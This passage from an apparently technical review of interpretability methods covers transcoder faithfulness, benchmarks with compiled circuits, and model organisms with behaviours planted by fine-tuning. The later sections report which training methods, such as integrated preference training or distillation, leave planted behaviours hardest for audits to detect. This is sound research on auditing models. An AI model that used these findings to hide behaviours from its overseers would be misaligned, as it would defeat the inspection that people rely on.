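Once a feature is active, having it write to more layers adds little to the training penalty. Some transcoders only limit the number of active features, so extra outputs add no penalty. Others apply a penalty that grows with the length of the feature's concatenated output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length √9 = 3, while the lengths for nine separate features would add up to 9. Training does not favor multi-layer features in this way when a transcoder reads and writes at only one layer, and one such transcoder trained on the Boolean network recovered the second step.

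The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in Qwen3-8B, a larger model. Its transcoder averaged ten active features per layer, with no fixed number for any one layer. Layer 3 had 13.8 and the last layer only 0.9, but the peak was 14.4, in layer 16 of 36. The high early and low late numbers fit the account of Lange and colleagues, but most of the computation had not moved into the first few layers.

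The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, it predicts "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering these features changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence. In an invented licence, it shifted the predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". Lange and colleagues found no matching features in the cross-layer transcoder, so there the prediction looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the true circuit is unknown and the per-layer explanation could be wrong. The steering results make that explanation more credible, but they don't show how much the model relies on those features without steering.

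Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original model lacks. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When the point (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the original layer has no special mechanism for it. Suppose this feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three positions. At (1, 1, 1), it gives (1, 1, 1), which matches the original. But if x₁ falls to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1) and the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

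Olah's proposed remedy is to match the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The extra loss is

L_J = ‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²,

which training can estimate cheaply using random directions. In the toy model it removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. This loss matches responses to small interventions on the layer's input. It should also penalise the shortcut in the Boolean network, where raising e slightly at (1, −1, 1, −1) raises i by the same amount in the original and not at all in the lookup table. Olah tested it on a single layer, however, and does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where neurons that serve several features blur the Jacobian.

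Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to penalise a feature's output to each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is 9 rather than 3. They had not tested it, but a commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

### Using the proxy in place of the original

One reply to these objections is to deploy the proxy in place of the original model. If the lookup table replaced the Boolean network, the table's one-step explanation would describe the system in use. The same reasoning applies to language models with a built-in concept layer, since they have no separate original to misrepresent.

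Causal proxy models are the strongest case for replacing a deployed model with its proxy. The BERT proxy scored 0.69 on the rating task, compared with 0.70 for the classifier. Its explanations were also more accurate for its own predictions than for the classifier's, with an error of 0.38 instead of 0.45. But 0.38 is still about half the error of the best earlier methods. Replacement removed the error caused by differences between the two models, but most of the error came from the swap failing to predict how the proxy itself would respond to an edited review. Outside the blocks reserved for concepts, the proxy is also as opaque as any other version of BERT.

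Transcoders are much further from being usable replacements. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a language model that ran entirely on cross-layer reconstructions kept its original top prediction on only about 50% of prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier still performed well when transcoders replaced its last few layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer. To explain a model's output on a single prompt, researchers therefore add the reconstruction errors back and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it depends on values computed from the original, so nobody could deploy it alone.

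Replacing the original model with a proxy also doesn't explain decisions the original has already made. A bank that switched to a readable proxy could explain its future refusals, but a customer refused last year would need an explanation of the old model.

### Checking the proxy's claims on the original

Researchers can instead use the proxy to generate hypotheses and test them on the original model. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From their transcoder, they hypothesized that the model first identifies Texas. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". As Šekrst and Geld point out, the answer comes from the original model even though the features belong to the transcoder, so a badly wrong proxy would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

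Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured how well such predictions hold in general. They ablated one feature in the original model and recorded the change in others. The predicted and measured strengths had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. They also made the same changes in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. A proxy is therefore more trustworthy over a short step than over a long chain, and cross-layer features are designed to cover long distances.

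Ameisen and colleagues had already recognised this risk. When the model completed an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in layer 1, which is easier to read and may only remove repetition. But they also hid that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, which the per-layer transcoders had shown.

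Testing only the features a proxy contains would not reveal a step that it omits. In the Boolean network, the lookup table correctly predicts the effect of changing an input. The error appears only if a researcher intervenes on something the proxy treats as irrelevant, for example by setting e, f, g and h to zero just before the second layer. On (1, −1, 1, −1), the original's answer then falls from 1 to 0, while the lookup table predicts no change. Lange and colleagues recommend tests like this, which block the connection between layers, to decide whether a feature really persists across layers or hides a separate step.

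Common quality scores do not include such a test. Zhuo and colleagues report that their transcoder increased the share of influence passing through readable features instead of reconstruction errors from 0.577 to 0.617. The lookup table would score perfectly on this measure because it has no reconstruction errors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, uses the term "end-to-end faithfulness" for the similarity of the images after replacement. Image similarity is a reasonable test of whether the transcoders can stand in for what they replace, but a weak test of whether they explain how it works.

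Checking hypotheses on the original model also takes work, because each one needs its own experiment and a person usually has to choose it. Ameisen and colleagues often changed several features at once and reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes a test easier to pass. Even so, only tests on the original can support a claim about how the deployed model works. Training the proxy on interventions in the original, as in causal distillation, Jacobian matching and the bridges between sparse and dense transformers, could reduce the number of hypotheses that fail. Researchers would then need to test the proxy on kinds of intervention left out of its training.

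## Test models with known circuits or planted behaviours

Testing a hypothesis on the original model shows whether that hypothesis holds, but not how often the method that produced it finds the right mechanism. To measure that, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. They can make one by training a chosen structure into a network, then check the method's findings against that structure.

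Circuits found in ordinary models are a poor standard for testing interpretability methods, because researchers found them with similar methods. A common example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose "Mary" over "John". Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the first MLP layer made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time, but the standard list of the circuit's parts omits this layer because the people who found the circuit did not study it. A method that reported the layer would therefore be penalised, perhaps wrongly.

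### Programs compiled into weights

Writing a model's weights directly is one way to know its circuit exactly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer without any training. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP layer sets a variable to 1 at each "x" and to 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages this variable over the tokens so far. On the input "x a c x", the variable is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

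The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold only the input, one only the variable and one only the output. Trained networks are much less neatly organised. In a compiled model, most weights and activations are zero and no two features share a direction, so a method could find much of the circuit just by ignoring the zeros.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix that converts between the large and small versions, using the loss

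L = L_output + Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖², summed over layers i,

where hᵢ and ĥᵢ are the outputs of layer i before and after compression. The model that counts "x" needed only 6 dimensions. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled model records a token's target position by setting one of several dimensions to 1, such as (0, 0, 1, 0) for the third place. The compressed model seemed to record it as a single number instead. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the program was then no longer an exact answer key, even though they had trained every layer to match.

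### How realistic the trained test models are

*InterpBench* trains its models by gradient descent, using strict interchange intervention training to preserve the known circuits. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the "Mary" and "John" circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from an earlier collection.

To check how realistic these networks are, Gupta and colleagues compared them with ordinary networks of the same size trained on the same tasks. The table gives two of their measures. The first is the KL divergence between histograms of the weights in one MLP matrix, which is zero if the histograms are identical. For the second, they used a circuit-finding method to reject parts of each network at various thresholds, set those parts to their averages and recorded the accuracy. The table shows the correlation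 between the two networks' accuracies across thresholds, averaged over five tasks.

| Network | Difference in weights | Correlation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict interchange intervention training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| The same without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The weight histogram is weak evidence, because shuffling the weights within a matrix would destroy the computation but leave the histogram unchanged. The correlation is more relevant, since it concerns how networks respond to the kind of tool the benchmark is meant to test. The strictness loss may make networks slightly less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to show this.

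Circuits were also usually easier to find in the compiled networks than in the trained ones, which supports the worry that compiled models are too easy a test. Both comparisons used networks trained on a single simple task, so they do not show that the benchmark resembles a language model.

### Comparing five circuit-finding methods

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five methods. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output, removing each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, much like the pruning of weight-sparse transformers. One version selects nodes and another selects connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection's value, for all connections at once. A variant of EAP with integrated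 gradients averages the gradient over several points between the original and swapped values.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The last column is the probability that ACDC's score on a random task is higher than the other method's score on a random task, with ties counted as half.

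| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

On the benchmark, ACDC was clearly better than plain EAP and node-based probing. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had shown little difference between ACDC and node-based probing.

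The advantage over connection-based probing is much less certain. The p-values seem to come from comparing methods task by task, so a tiny but consistent advantage can be statistically significant. A p-value of 0.028 would also not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The safer conclusion is that ACDC, connection-based probing and EAP with integrated gradients performed about equally well.

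### Small gradients in the trained models

Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small. They suggest that this came from training the models until they passed 100% of the swaps, and that it could explain why plain EAP and node-based probing did badly. ACDC does not use gradients.

For example, suppose a network chooses between two answers using a score z, with the loss log(1 + e^−z), and swapping an important connection reverses the sign of z. EAP estimates the change in loss by multiplying the change in z by the loss's slope at the starting value of z.

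| Change in z | True change in loss | EAP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10 to −10 | 10 | 0.0009 |

When the network is very confident, the loss is almost flat at the starting point, so EAP misses nearly the whole effect. Using the average slope along the path from 10 to −10 instead gives the correct effect of 10. This fits the finding that EAP did much better with integrated gradients.

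The gradients must have shrunk unevenly, because dividing every estimate by 1,000 would not change the ranking of connections. For example, if EAP averages its estimates over many inputs, the few inputs on which the network is least confident could largely determine the ranking.

Language models are often unsure which token comes next, so EAP may work better on them than on these test models. But Gupta and colleagues also note that earlier research had reported problems with EAP, so its low score may partly reflect real flaws in the method. They do not report gradients for the ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. If those were equally small, the cause would be extreme accuracy on easy tasks rather than training on interventions. Repeating the comparison on checkpoints from earlier in training would show how much the ranking depends on confidence.

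Until someone does this, the ranking is good evidence that ACDC can recover simple circuits, but weak evidence that it would beat gradient-based methods on an ordinary language model. The benchmark's answer key may also be partly wrong. It counts any connection outside the intended circuit as a mistake, but ablations suggest that some nodes outside it still matter.

### Circuits that share components

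Each *InterpBench* model performs only one task, so it has too few features to test sparse autoencoders on features that share neurons. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to build models in which several known circuits use the same MLP layer. The tasks included checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. Each circuit had its own attention heads, and an extra token at the start of the input indicated which task to perform.

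An interchange intervention between tasks can copy the task token from a bracket example into a letter example. The high-level model must then compute whether a string of letters has balanced brackets. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had it replace the letters with random brackets, which makes the correct answer after such a swap somewhat arbitrary.

They released the trained models but ran out of time to train sparse autoencoders on them or to check whether any neurons had taken on several roles. They also noted that such models are hard to use as a test, because if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, it might have missed them, or the training might not have produced the intended circuits.

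Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the tasks then available in *InterpBench* and found that some did not work as intended and others required only memorisation. The five they considered most robust included the two tasks with numerical outputs. Averaging all the nodes outside the circuit did the most damage on those two tasks, so the most interesting programs may have the least reliable ground-truth circuits.

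### Models with a planted behaviour

Other test models have a known behaviour rather than a known circuit. Researchers fine-tune a language model to do something unusual, such as giving false advice about baking, and then check whether an interpretability method reveals it. They call such a model a model organism. The known answer covers only the model's behaviour, because nobody specifies how the model should compute that behaviour.

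These tests can be too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms based on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and the model it came from on unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of ( h_fine-tuned − h_original ).

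Adding a multiple of δ to the organism's activations made it write text like its fine-tuning data. A language model given the results of this and similar analyses identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without those results, it did so for only 39%, even when allowed ten times as many prompts to the organisms. Ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied data, left few or no such traces.

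The likely reason is that every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always representing that subject. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested, and lowered it on general text for two of them.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. With equal amounts, the language model could no longer reliably identify the purpose. But the organisms also learned the false facts less well, especially in one of the three models, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

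### Comparing training methods at equal strength

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 61 model organisms trained to separate the effect of the training method from the strength of the behaviour. The researchers made them from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and planted one of three behaviours in each organism: giving false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of military matters.

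Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six fine-tuned a finished model on transcripts that show the behaviour, documents that describe it, or pairs of responses that train the model to prefer the one showing it. They used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, placed the preference pairs in an earlier stage of the model's development. For OLMo, whose training data are public, they repeated the original preference training with less than 2.5% of the pairs changed or added. This is closer to how a developer might introduce a behaviour by accident.

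The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until each method produced a similar rate of the behaviour on relevant prompts. In OLMo, this rate was roughly 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. On new prompts, the rates for nearly all versions of a behaviour were within six percentage points of the rate for the integrated version. On average, the behaviour appeared in only 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts. The main results exclude the submarine models trained on documents because ordinary outputs from some of them already revealed the behaviour.

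They then tried four interpretability methods, mostly on the difference between an organism's activations and those of the model before training:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, described the differences, and another model guessed the behaviour.
- Steering added the differences to the organism's activations, and another model guessed the behaviour from the resulting text.
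- The logit lens passed the differences through the model's output layer to see which tokens they favoured.
- The Jacobian lens did the same with a correction for how later layers change the representation.

Integrated training usually produced the organisms that were hardest to interpret. Guesses based on activation oracles were right 10.8% of the time for these organisms, compared with an average of 41.1% for all trained organisms. Steering gave a similar result. The logit lens's best score on the integrated OLMo model that favours Italian food was unusually high, but it came from a layer where all the Italian-food scores were within noise.

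The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The last two columns give the percentage of probability that went to relevant tokens among the 100 most likely ones.

| Training method | Rate of behaviour (%) | Second-last layer (%) | Last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preferences | 80.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Later preferences, mixed | 77.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Later preferences, unmixed | 74.9 | 10.1 | 20.8 |
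| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2 | 0.3 | 68.7 |

In the last layer, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, although the models mention submarines at similar rates. But the model that scores highest there scores lowest one layer earlier. How interpretable an organism seems therefore depends on which layer the researcher examines as well as on how the model was trained. Without access to the earlier model, the 68.7% in the last row fell to about 0.001%.

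Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated training data did not reliably make model organisms harder to interpret. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding by Minder and colleagues, perhaps partly because the later study kept the strength of the behaviour constant. Its unrelated data also contained many duplicates, which may have made the mixing less effective.

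The source of the training data also mattered. Replacing examples adapted from existing datasets with fully synthetic ones made the submarine behaviour harder to detect. Changing the order of the data made little difference, but this was tested only on the cake models, most of which were hard to interpret anyway.

Distillation can also produce organisms that are hard to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues trained Gemma models on responses from OLMo organisms, and OLMo models on responses from Gemma organisms. At similar rates of behaviour, guesses from activation oracles were right only 16.3% of the time for these students. The students may be harder to interpret because they learned from their teacher's ordinary responses rather than from unusual fine-tuning text. This does not necessarily make them a more realistic test, and the case for realism is weaker for distillation than for integrated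 training.

### What success and failure on a test model show

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum standard, not as full validation. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument for *InterpBench*. Its models are small and perform one task each, so a method that cannot find their circuits will not give faithful results on advanced language models. A method that does find them might still fail on a large model that performs many tasks.

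This argument assumes that the test models are easier in every way that matters to the method. They are smaller, but their gradients may be no easier to use. EAP could fail on a small, very confident network and still work on a larger, less confident one. A failure therefore counts against a method only if the answer key is right and the cause of the failure is also present in ordinary models.

A method's success can likewise depend on peculiarities of the test models. The language model in Minder and colleagues' study relied on traces that ordinary chat training mostly does not leave. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method on test models made in many ways, and matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour.

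Their negative results are harder to attribute to a single peculiarity, because the methods often failed across several kinds of training and on two base models. They failed even though the planted behaviours were simple and an earlier version of the model was usually available for comparison. Someone auditing a new frontier model for a subtler behaviour may not have a suitable earlier version, so these failures are a reason to be cautious about what such an audit would miss.
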